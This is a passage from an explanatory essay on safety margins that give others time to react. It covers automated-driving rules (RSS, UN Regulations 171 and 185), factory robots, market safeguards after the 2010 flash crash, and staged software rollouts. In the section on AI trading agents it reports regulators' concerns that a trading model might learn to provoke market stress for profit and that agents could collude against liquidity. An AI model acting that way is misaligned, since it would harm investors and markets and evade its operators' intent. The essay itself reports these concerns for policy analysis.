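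This reserve shrinks when the car changing lanes is slower. At 60 kilometres per hour, with a car approaching at 130, the clause requires a gap of about 87 metres, but the reserve is under 0.9 seconds because the one-second gap is shorter in metres and closes faster. A late response surely matters most when a slow car pulls out into fast traffic, so this looks like a weakness in the clause. A reserve based on the closing speed would fix it.

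If the system detects no vehicle in the other lane, it must assume that one is just beyond the range of its rear sensors, travelling at the speed limit or at 130 kilometres per hour, whichever is lower. On a road with a 130 limit, a car travelling at 90 therefore needs a rear sensor range of at least 50 metres, and a car travelling at 60 needs at least 87. For lane changes that the system proposes and the driver confirms, the assumed speed is ten per cent above the limit, still capped at 130, to allow for some speeding.

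Other provisions prevent the car from then closing the gap by braking. If it will slow down during the lane change, it must include that deceleration in the calculation and brake no harder than 2 metres per second squared. If the vehicle behind still has too little headway when the lane change ends, the car must not brake any harder for at least two seconds afterwards. Both limits have exceptions for emergencies.

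The car must also indicate for at least three seconds before it crosses the line. A shorter time is acceptable if national traffic rules allow it and other road users still get enough notice. The distance calculation counts only visible sideways movement, not the indicator, so a driver who misses the indicator still has the assumed 1.4 seconds. The manoeuvre should be one continuous movement without undue delay, which resembles the shipping rule against a succession of small alterations.

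The distance requirement begins "The system shall be designed to". UNECE uses this wording for requirements that are easier to verify from the design, for example by analysing the control strategy, than from performance. Approval authorities therefore won't necessarily measure any of this on a road.

### Who carries the duty

When the front car brakes, the rear car is the affected party, and the RSS rule for following makes it responsible for its own reaction margin. This works because the following driver can choose the gap. When another car enters a driver's lane, that driver has no such choice, so Regulation 171 makes the car changing lanes responsible for the margin.

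RSS does much the same for cut-ins, by a different method. It defines a safe sideways distance as well as a safe following distance, and a situation is dangerous only when both are too small. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If one car was already behind the other in the same lane, the rear car must brake. If they were in neighbouring lanes and one moved across, the sideways distance became unsafe last, so that car must stop moving sideways. If the car that should respond fails to, the other has a backup duty, like a stand-on vessel at sea, to evade it when it can do so without causing another accident.

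Both sets of rules place the duty on the same party, but RSS requires a much larger gap. With the illustrative values used above, the RSS gap for the 90-against-130 lane change would be about 180 metres, roughly three times the larger figure under Regulation 171. The main reason is that RSS assumes the merging car might brake as hard as possible right after merging, while Regulation 171 assumes it won't and restricts its braking. RSS also assumes that the approaching car might still be accelerating at first. Even if the approaching car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, the RSS gap would be 89 metres.

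### Making other drivers brake

A merging example shows why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a rule against ever affecting other drivers as over-cautious. Suppose a car merging at 90 km/h had to let a car approaching at 130 km/h carry on undisturbed. If it accelerated at 1 metre per second squared, it would take 11 seconds to match the other car's speed and would lose 62 metres of the gap in that time. To still have a one-second gap at the end, it would need to start with about 98 metres behind it. In a lane where cars drive at 130 km/h with two seconds between them, the gaps are only 72 metres, so the car could never merge.

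It could under Regulation 171. It needs 50 metres behind it, which leaves about 17 metres in front after subtracting its own length, and the car in front is pulling away. The driver behind has to slow down, but not sharply. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to junctions. A car waiting at a stop sign may pull out in front of a car with priority if that car can stop in time, and they call this crucial in dense traffic.

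Regulation 171 also contains a weaker version of the rule that RSS rejects. When the system proposes a lane change for the driver to confirm, it must *aim* not to make an approaching vehicle slow down unless the traffic makes it necessary. It seems better to combine this preference with a firm limit on how hard others must brake than to use either alone. Without the preference, a limit of 3 metres per second squared could become a target, with cars routinely making others brake that hard on half-empty roads.

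*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) examines what RSS commits a car to when it permits this kind of driving. The paper uses a version of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In this version, each action leaves some futures open and rules out others, and a car ought to do whatever all of its best actions guarantee.

They translated several RSS rules into this logic, including "Right-of-way is given, not taken", under which a car must not proceed until others let it. They derived another rule from the passage on over-cautious driving, that a car trying to change lanes should not deliberately wait for others to give it the right of way. They conclude that RSS sometimes requires a car to force its way, rather than just allowing it to.

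Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that a car can have both obligations, even though the two rules seem to contradict each other. This is possible if the car's best action leaves open a future in which it pushes in without the right of way, and its later choices avoid that future. They call this result counter-intuitive.

The conclusion about forcing its way in probably makes RSS sound more aggressive than it is. The logic deliberately leaves out speeds and distances, so it can't distinguish making a driver ease off the accelerator from making a driver brake hard. It also treats waiting for a perfect gap as the same as waiting for another driver to give way. The distance formulas allow many cases between the two, such as entering a gap that nobody offered while still leaving the driver behind plenty of time to react. The analysis does show that a rule written only in words, such as "don't wait for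 ever", also needs a number.

Their other finding is more serious for reaction margins. RSS calculates each pair of cars separately, so a car is responsible only for collisions between itself and another road user. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a driver who brakes repeatedly, so that the car behind brakes too and a third car runs into it. They prove that, in their logic, if a car isn't required to refrain from facilitating such a crash, it is permitted to facilitate it. The third car would stop in time if every driver kept the RSS distance. Many drivers don't, so a car that leaves enough margin for the driver directly behind can still leave too little for the next one.

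### UN Regulation 185 and unreasonable disruption

Regulation 171 covers cars with a supervising driver. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum approved rules for cars that do all the driving themselves. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month. That estimate was too early for UN Regulation 185, the part of the rules for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it becomes law only if no more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. It will therefore remain a draft until the end of January 2027.

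The draft addresses other road users in paragraph 6.1.2.3, which concerns unreasonable disruption of traffic. The word "unreasonable" is hard to interpret because almost any driving makes somebody adjust. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises clearer guidance on the paragraph that the United Kingdom proposed in April 2026. The proposal clarifies that the requirement allows normal interaction with traffic, even when others technically have to adapt their speed. Its examples are joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn across oncoming traffic. An earlier wording used "prevent" instead of "allow", which could have suggested the over-cautious rule that RSS rejects.

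The guidance was still in development late in the year. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, lists a version that the responsible UN working party submitted for the forum's November session.

The examples cover easy cases, and the hard ones seem to have no number. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft of the sister regulation, which also covers countries such as the United States where manufacturers certify their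 own cars. The draft does require that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision".

The European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), similarly require "appropriate distances from other road users" and behaviour that avoids disrupting the flow of traffic, without giving a figure for either in that clause.

So the more of the driving a car does, the less precisely these rules specify the time it must leave others. This is defensible, because one clause can cover motorway lane changes but not every junction, car park and roadworks. But it leaves each manufacturer to choose its own assumptions about other drivers, who never learn what those assumptions are. An approval authority could help by requiring the safety case to state the response time and braking strength assumed for other drivers.

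### Robots that need no reaction

Factory robots show what happens when designers expect nothing of the other party. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization, covers robots that share a workspace with people, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has since taken over its content. One of its methods keeps the robot far enough from a person that it can always stop before they meet. The required separation is the sum of

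- the distance the person could walk while the robot reacts and stops
- the distance the robot moves before it starts to brake
- the robot's stopping distance
- how far a hand or arm could reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect it
- the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose that a robot arm moves towards a worker at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then stops in 0.4 seconds. At the usual assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the worker covers 0.8 metres in those 0.5 seconds. The robot travels 0.1 metres before it brakes and 0.2 metres while braking. With another 0.3 metres for reach and measurement errors, the margin is 1.4 metres.

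This sum doesn't include the worker's response time. The robot will stop before the worker reaches it, even if they have their back to it, are wearing ear defenders and keep walking towards it. The worker's required time is zero because they don't have to do anything, so the margin doesn't need to allow for slow responses.

The formula still assumes that the person moves at walking speed. Someone running at 2.5 metres per second would cover 1.25 metres before the robot stopped, 0.45 metres more than the formula allows for.

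RSS rejects essentially this rule for cars. It works in a factory because a stationary robot is usually safe and stopping it only loses production, whereas a car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger for everyone behind it. If any other machine can stop or wait at any moment without harming anyone, its designers don't need to rely on other people's reactions, and relying on them anyway is a choice to save time or money.

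### Choosing the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the RSS parameters, because those values determine what road users may assume about one another. They accept that the values could differ between dry, wet and icy roads.

B, the front car's maximum braking, is the hardest value to choose because it cannot be determined from the car behind. Suppose B is set to 8 metres per second squared, but the front car can brake at 9. In the worst case, a follower at exactly 103 metres hits it at about 25 kilometres per hour. Raising B makes such crashes rarer but the gaps longer. At the extreme, B would allow for every vehicle ahead stopping instantly, and the required gap would be 159 metres.

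Regulation 171 has the same difficulty with the car behind. Most vehicles can brake at 3 metres per second squared on a dry road, but on ice a car may manage only 1. A driver there in the 90-against-130 example who responded exactly on time would still collide at about 20 kilometres per hour, despite the 50-metre gap. The clause has no separate figure for ice, so protection on icy roads depends on whether the manufacturer has declared them outside the system's limits.

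Crowded roads create a strong incentive to shorten all of these margins. At 30 metres per second, a lane carries about 1,000 cars an hour if they are 103 metres apart and about 1,660 with two-second gaps. It would carry more than 8,000 with the 8-metre gaps that RSS would permit among machines that react quickly and brake hard. Using a machine's quick reactions to shorten gaps is safe in a lane containing only such machines, but dangerous for any human driver among them.

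Other cars also move into long gaps. When two cars travel at the same speed, Regulation 171 lets one move in front of the other with a one-second gap, which is 30 metres at 30 metres per second. If the car behind follows RSS with the cautious values, it now has less than a third of its safe distance and has to drop back. That opens a new gap, which another car can legally enter. If a regulator set the following distance without considering the merging distance, cautious cars could fall back continually in heavy traffic, making the drivers behind them brake each time.

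## Margins written as delays and pauses: financial markets

Market rules often create a reaction margin at the exchange instead of relying on each trader to leave one. This is because every order passes through the exchange's computers, so the exchange can delay orders or stop trading for everyone at once, whereas a cautious driver can't stop others from filling the gap ahead.

For each share or contract, an exchange keeps an *order book*, a list of offers to buy and sell with their prices and quantities. Suppose the best offers to buy are for 500 shares at $100 and 500 at $99. Someone who sells 1,000 shares at once uses up both, and the next seller gets less than $99. *Market makers* are firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices. They lose money if the price moves before they can change their offers, so they offer less when they are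 unsure. A market is *liquid* when people can trade large amounts without moving the price much.

A large sale affects the market makers who buy first and the investors who would buy at a slightly lower price but haven't noticed the sale yet. If the sale uses up offers to buy faster than those investors can add new ones, the price can collapse even though enough people would have been willing to buy.

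### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, bad economic news from Europe had made US markets nervous all day. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a member of the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), put the contracts' value at over $4 billion and noted that sellers were already struggling to find buyers.

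The company left the selling to a program, which sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. No rule forbade this, so the sale was nominally permitted in the sense used earlier.

The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, published their joint findings that September. Within the previous 12 months, the same company had made a sale at least as large, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts in that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, an average of at most 250 a minute. This time, the company sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, or about 3,750 a minute.

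Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, firms whose software trades within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Each resale counted as volume, so the program could sell faster even though few new buyers had arrived.

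By 2:45 offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. The price fell more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. An investor who needed ten minutes to notice the fall, look for news and get approval to buy would have been five and a half minutes too late.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange, CME, paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. The price stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The program kept selling as prices rose, until about 2:51.

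The five-second pause applied only to the futures. In the share market, many firms' trading programs had stopped automatically when prices moved beyond preset limits, so that staff could check what was happening. These stops gave each firm time to think but removed the offers that everyone else depended on. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. The Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by nearly 1,000 points and then recovered to close 348 down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

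The selling program's contribution to the crash is disputed. CME objected that the program accounted for less than 9 per cent of trading while it ran, and that it sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating the E-mini market with large orders he meant to cancel, and prosecutors said he had contributed to the crash. No one can know whether prices would have recovered without the pause. The recovery began within moments of the pause, which suggests that the pause helped, but this is a single event with nothing to compare it with.

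### Price swings faster than a person can react

Much smaller crashes happen far more often. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012, revised 2013), by the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues, reports 18,520 of them in US share prices from 2006 to 2011, or about 14 per trading day. An event counted if the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 per cent, all within 1.5 seconds.

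Johnson and colleagues argue that the pattern of these events changes below about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They interpret this as a shift from a market of people and machines to one in which only machines can take part. For comparison, they note that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that the king is in danger.

But a fast price change doesn't require fast decisions. A person can place a single large order that uses up many offers in a few milliseconds. Tobias Braun and colleagues found in 2018 that one order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60 per cent of the events they studied. Anton Golub and colleagues had earlier attributed such events to a type of order that trades through one exchange's book without a check for better prices elsewhere.

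*To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) shows that trades made at different moments can reach the market-wide data feed together. An event timed from that feed could therefore look faster than it was.

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) later compared several years of US data in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* and found that liquidity plays the dominant role in how these events arise. This fits the single-order explanation, because the same order moves the price much further when the book has few offers.

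Under either explanation, a person has a negative reaction margin, because nobody can stop a crash that is over in half a second. A pause can break the chain if programs are reacting to one another, but if one order is too big for the order book, the exchange can refuse to fill it below a certain price, so that nobody has to react.

### Circuit breakers and price bands

A *circuit breaker* stops trading after a large price move. The United States already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) noted that they did not trigger that day. After 2:30 p.m. they required a 20 per cent fall, and the Dow was down about 9 per cent at its lowest point.

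Under the current rules, trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. Neither pause applies in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day.

Individual shares also have *price bands*, which regulators introduced after the flash crash. For a large company's share that has averaged $100 over the past five minutes, they work like this:

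1. For most of the day, nobody can trade the share below $95 or above $105.
2. If sellers are offering the share at $95 and nobody buys, a 15-second clock starts.
3. If buyers take those offers or the sellers withdraw them within 15 seconds, trading continues.
4. Otherwise trading in the share stops for five minutes on every US exchange.
5. The exchange that lists the share collects orders during the pause and restarts trading with an auction.

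A buyer who first notices the fall when the price reaches $95 has 5 minutes and 15 seconds before trading restarts. If that buyer needs 4 minutes to look for news and place an order, the margin is 75 seconds. The bands also protect the seller, because an order sent by mistake cannot trade at a penny.

Rules that stop trading can make people hurry to trade first. Someone who may need cash today has a reason to sell before a halt, and that reason gets stronger as the market nears the threshold. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5 per cent and ended trading for the day if it fell 7 per cent. On 7 January, the first halt came within 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, prices reached the second threshold in about a minute. Regulators suspended the scheme after it had been in force for four trading days.

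China's two thresholds were probably too close together. They were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had to do so at once. The first two US thresholds are six points apart, and on the four days in March 2020 when the first one triggered a halt, prices never reached the second. A working group of US exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges were judging their own system, but the outcome was clearly better than China's.

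Halts in some securities can also leave less time for people trading others. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Market makers price a fund from the shares the fund holds, so when some of those shares stopped trading, nobody could be sure what the fund was worth. Market makers then offered to trade less, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

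### Races between machines

Market makers face a shorter deadline every time public information changes a price. Suppose the E-mini rises in Chicago. A fund in New York that holds the same 500 stocks is now worth slightly more, but market makers are still offering its shares at the old price. They send messages to cancel those offers while other firms send orders to accept them. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so a market maker has to sell at the old price if a buy order arrives before its cancellation.

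Most market data don't show these races, because they omit the losers' messages. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses London Stock Exchange records that include failed attempts to trade or cancel. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the data cover 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, for shares in the FTSE 350 index of large British companies.

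"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" reports that firms raced to trade each FTSE 100 share about once a minute. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, in which light travels 1.5 to 3 kilometres. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

The average race was worth only about half of the smallest possible price change. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost traders about 0.5 basis points, or £50 on a £1 million trade, because market makers recover their losses by charging everyone slightly more. Getting rid of the races would cut the market's cost of liquidity by 17 per cent, and around $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide. The researchers extrapolated the last figure from one exchange in 2015, so it is much less certain than the count of races.

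The market maker's available time ends when the first buying order arrives, and its required time is how long its cancellation takes. If it competes against five equally fast firms, it loses five races in six. Buying faster equipment helps only until the others buy it too. Delaying everyone equally doesn't help either, because it postpones the order and the cancellation by the same amount.

### Delays on incoming orders

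The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through about 60 kilometres of coiled cable. The delay protects customers who let IEX adjust the prices of their orders. An investor can place an order to buy at the best current price, for example, and IEX updates the order whenever that price moves on another exchange.

Suppose the price falls from $10.00 to $9.99 elsewhere. A fast trader sends IEX an order to sell at $10.00, which reaches the coil after 200 microseconds. The new price reaches IEX's computer after 250 microseconds. Without the coil, the order would arrive 50 microseconds before the new price, and the trader would sell at the old one. The coil delays the order until 550 microseconds, by which time IEX has already lowered the investor's price.

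This works because IEX doesn't delay its own adjustments. A market maker that sets its own prices isn't protected this way, because its cancellations also have to pass through the coil. IEX later added an order type that automatically reprices such offers when a formula predicts the price is about to change. The trading firm Citadel Securities challenged the SEC's approval of this order type and lost in court in 2022.

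Other exchanges have tried delaying only the people who accept offers, while letting market makers cancel immediately. This gives market makers a positive margin, but they can also use the time to avoid large orders. An investor who wants 10,000 shares, for example, may have to buy from several exchanges at once. A market maker that sees the first purchase can withdraw its offer elsewhere before the rest of the order arrives. The investor then has to pay more because the offer they relied on was not really available.

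In 2020 the SEC rejected one such plan, a delay of up to 4 milliseconds at the exchange Cboe EDGA, because the exchange had not shown that the plan would be fair to traders. The delay was eleven times as long as IEX's. If a delay is much longer than the protected party needs to correct an old price, that party can use the extra time to take advantage of the other side.

Evidence from exchanges that adopted delays is mixed. In 2015, Canada's TSX Alpha introduced a delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds but exempted many market makers' orders. Haoming Chen and colleagues found that market makers there benefited while trading became more expensive on other exchanges. Bank of Canada researchers studied the same change and found no evidence that it affected trading costs across the market. The exchange changed its fees at the same time, so the effect of the delay is hard to isolate.

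The economist Edwin Hu found that market quality improved overall after IEX became a full exchange in 2016. But IEX handles only a few per cent of US share trading, so this finding doesn't show what would happen if every exchange delayed orders. NYSE American copied IEX's 350-microsecond delay in 2017 and dropped it in 2019. An exchange that slows down alone risks losing business, because traders can send their orders to an exchange with no delay.

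### Frequent batch auctions

The economists Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a more thorough change in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together:

1. During the interval, traders can send, change or cancel orders, and nothing trades.
2. At the end, the exchange adds up how much people want to buy and sell at each price.
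3. It finds the price at which the two amounts match, and everyone who trades gets that price.
4. Orders that don't trade stay for the next auction unless their owners cancel them.

Being first within the interval brings no advantage. Say that the fastest firm hears about a price change 0.1 milliseconds before a market maker does. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, the head start matters only if the news arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds before an auction, or one time in a thousand. With auctions every 10 milliseconds, it matters one time in a hundred. In general,

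share of news for which speed matters = head start / auction interval

Even in those cases, several fast firms may want to buy at the old price. They then have to outbid one another, which pushes the auction price towards the new value and leaves each firm less profit. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* describes this as a move from competing on speed to competing on price.

In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues argue that market makers would offer more liquidity if they weren't constantly losing races, and that this should make small flash crashes less likely. They also point out that continuous markets are designed as if computers and communications were infinitely fast.

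Auctions would still add some risk, since traders would have to wait to learn whether they had bought anything. A trader who wants to buy in one market and sell in another could complete only one of the two trades. If other exchanges kept trading continuously, their prices would also move between auctions, and traders would benefit from being able to act just before each auction.

Exchanges have used auctions like these. Cboe's European exchange runs auctions of up to 100 milliseconds alongside continuous trading. The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Exchanges earn money by selling fast connections, so they have little reason to remove the advantage of speed.

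### Order limits and kill switches

An order limit applies to one trader rather than to the whole market, as the other devices do. Exchanges and brokers can cap how many orders a program sends per second, how large they are and how much money they commit. A *kill switch* cancels all of a firm's open orders and blocks new ones.

A limit on order rates and a kill switch work best together, because the limit determines how much damage a program does before someone uses the switch. European Union rules require trading firms to have both, along with monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds. Suppose a faulty program sends orders of $10,000 each, the alert takes five seconds, and the person on duty needs another 60 to understand it and press the switch. By then, the firm has committed $650 million if the program sends 1,000 orders a second, or $6.5 million if the limit holds it to 10.

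In that example, the person takes only a minute to respond, which may be optimistic. In August 2012, a faulty program at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Pressing a kill switch can also leave a firm holding shares it meant to sell immediately, so staff have a reason to check before they act.

The European rules include a limit that doesn't depend on anyone noticing. After a set number of repeated trades, the trading system switches itself off until a designated person turns it back on. A program that fails while its supervisor is at lunch then stops by itself. (Pauses for the reviewers of software agents can follow the same principle.)

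These controls mainly protect the firm and its broker from losses. They protect other traders only if someone sets the limits with the market in mind. The program that sold 75,000 contracts in 2010 was working as its owner intended, so no one at that company had a reason to press a kill switch.

### Time for programs and time for people

The longest of these delays is more than two million times the shortest, and they help different parties.

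| Device | Length | Who gains enough time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| IEX's delay | 350 microseconds | The exchange's own pricing program |
| Batch auction | 10 to 100 milliseconds | Traders' programs |
| Pause in E-mini trading in 2010 | 5 seconds | Traders' programs, and perhaps a person with an order ready |
| Price band and trading pause | 15 seconds, then 5 minutes | A trader at a desk |
| Market-wide halt | 15 minutes or the rest of the day | Investment and risk managers |

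A trading program needs only enough time to receive a new price and recalculate its offers, but people need time to find out why the price changed, whether the data are right and how much more they can afford to lose. A program can update its prices correctly thousands of times while nobody at the firm understands what is happening.

The five-second pause in 2010 may have worked because most of the parties that had to respond first were programs. A person could hardly have investigated the fall in five seconds. In the share market, firms had switched their programs off and staff had to decide whether to resume, and most prices did not return to normal until about 3 p.m. The pause therefore does not show that five seconds is enough for a market to recover when people have to make that decision.

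Longer pauses have a drawback too, because anyone who needs to sell during a 15-minute halt can't. Using several lengths therefore seems sensible, as US markets do, with a brief pause for sudden movements and a long one for large falls. Short delays may be useful to machines, but they shouldn't count as human oversight.

### AI agents as traders

Regulators now expect AI agents to take over some trading decisions. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. *Agents of change* (2026), by Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, focuses on agents that respond alike to the same prompts or triggers and so amplify price swings. Breeden suggests studying market-wide safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading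 if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Breeden also thinks that having a human approve every action by an agent is unlikely to be realistic.

Limits on individual traders can fail when many agents respond alike. Suppose buyers can absorb 1,000 contracts a minute, and each agent may sell at most 250. One agent selling at that limit leaves the others ample time to react. But if twenty agents use the same model and respond to the same news by selling at their limit, they sell 5,000 a minute, faster than the program in 2010.

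In November 2026, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee similarly said that widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). This could happen even if each system works as intended. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that another committee member, Jonathan Hall, warned that trading agents could also collude and threaten the supply of liquidity.

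US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said the same month that agents might move deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Even without agents, Silicon Valley Bank had too little time to respond when customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023. It could not arrange enough emergency borrowing before regulators closed it the next day. Circuit breakers can pause share trading in such situations, but a bank that stops withdrawals for 15 minutes is likely to frighten its remaining customers.

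For now, few firms give agents much freedom. In a survey that the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026, 46 per cent of firms answering the full survey had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy and 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all financial services, and the committee thinks firms still make limited use of agents in the most important functions. The human traders interviewed for *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents, though they have an interest in saying so. Breeden thinks the situation could change quickly.

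The existing delays may be poorly suited to these agents. An agent built on a large language model can take seconds or minutes to work through a decision, so it would lose any race that a 350-microsecond delay affects. It might also need more than five seconds to reconsider after a pause, but it might still move money well before a risk manager understood why. If many traders used such agents, exchanges would probably need to test pauses against the agents' actual response times.

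*Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market that the Bank for International Settlements is building with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project, still under way in June 2026, will compare portfolio managers based on language models with ones that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The plans also include market stress and possible interventions. Researchers could use the simulations to measure how quickly prices fall when the agents sell together, and so learn how early a pause has to start.

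## Margins written as staged changes and notice periods: shared computer systems

Companies that run large computer networks control them centrally, as a stock exchange controls its market, but they often use that control to change everything at once. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, can send a new setting to 90 per cent of its servers within seconds. If the setting contains a mistake, the servers can fail before anyone sees an alarm, even if an authorised engineer made the change and it passed the automatic checks.

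Of the people affected, the company's own engineers are usually the ones who must respond, because only they can undo the change. Customers suffer from the outage too, but often they can only wait.

### How the harm adds up

The harm from a faulty change depends on how many machines it reaches and how long they stay broken:

harm = machines reached × (detection time + decision time + rollback time)

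*Rollback* means going back to the previous version. If the change is still spreading during that time, each stretch needs its own calculation.

Suppose a company has one million machines and releases an update that crashes every machine it reaches. The company's monitoring takes 20 minutes to raise an alarm, an engineer takes 5 to decide what to do, and the rollback takes 10. If the update reaches every machine within a minute, they are all down for about 35 minutes, or 35 million machine-minutes in total.

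In a *staged rollout*, the company sends the update to 1 per cent of machines, then 10 per cent, then all of them. Between steps it waits for an *observation period*, here 30 minutes, so that faults have time to appear. The alarm comes after 20 minutes and the engineer stops the rollout after 25. Only 10,000 machines have crashed, and the harm is 350,000 machine-minutes, a hundredth of the other figure.

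The engineer's margin for stopping the next step is the observation period minus the detection and decision times, which leaves 5 minutes. Rollback time doesn't count because stopping the next step is enough to protect the other machines. If detection takes more than 5 minutes longer, the margin turns negative and the update moves to the next step before the engineer can stop it.

| Detection time | Share reached | Harm if staged | Harm if released to all at once |
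|---|---|---|---|
| 20 min | 1% | 0.35 million machine-minutes | 35 million |
| 40 min | 10% | 2.8 million | 55 million |
| 70 min | 100% | 28.3 million | 85 million |

The table optimistically assumes that monitoring works equally well however few machines have the update. Suppose 0.1 per cent of requests normally fail and a milder fault raises this to 2 per cent on updated machines. While only 1 per cent of machines have the update, the company-wide failure rate rises from 0.1 to about 0.12 per cent, and nobody is likely to notice. Engineers can detect the fault by comparing the updated machines with the rest, which shows 2 per cent against 0.1.

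Rare faults are harder to catch. If an update crashes only one machine in 10,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the first 10,000 machines crashes. A few machines would almost certainly crash in the second step, but engineers might mistake these crashes for ordinary breakdowns.

Twenty minutes is a realistic time for detecting a fault. In February 2026, a faulty setting in a safety filter disrupted all of Google's Gemini models for business customers. Google Cloud (2026) reported that its monitoring alerted engineers 17 minutes after the disruption began, and that full service returned after 1 hour and 58 minutes.

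### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software runs on its customers' computers and receives frequent updates about new kinds of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows machines an update that made the software try to read a 21st input value when it had only 20, which crashed Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), earlier tests missed the mismatch because the test files accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never tried to read that value.

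CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) notes that machines that came online later were unaffected. The withdrawal came too late for machines that had already crashed. Many of them crashed again every time they started, so somebody had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million machines. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to be back online.

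The rollback was quick to send but took days to take effect, so this case was much worse than the million-machine example. A first stage covering 1 per cent of the machines would have crashed about 85,000 of them.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard applied to the attack-detection updates, which the company treated as configuration data rather than code, so even customers who stayed a version behind received them immediately.

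The company has since started releasing these updates in stages too, with an observation period after each stage. Customers can also choose when and where to install them. A hospital could, for example, update a few test machines first and the rest four hours later. That gives its staff a margin they didn't have in 2024, but leaves most of the hospital's machines without the latest protection for those four hours.

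### Google Cloud, June 2025

A staged rollout can only catch a fault that appears during the rollout. On 29 May 2025, Google added new code to Service Control, the system that checks whether requests to its cloud services are authorised and within the customer's quota. It released the code region by region and saw no problems, because the faulty part ran only when Service Control read a certain kind of policy, and no such policy existed yet.

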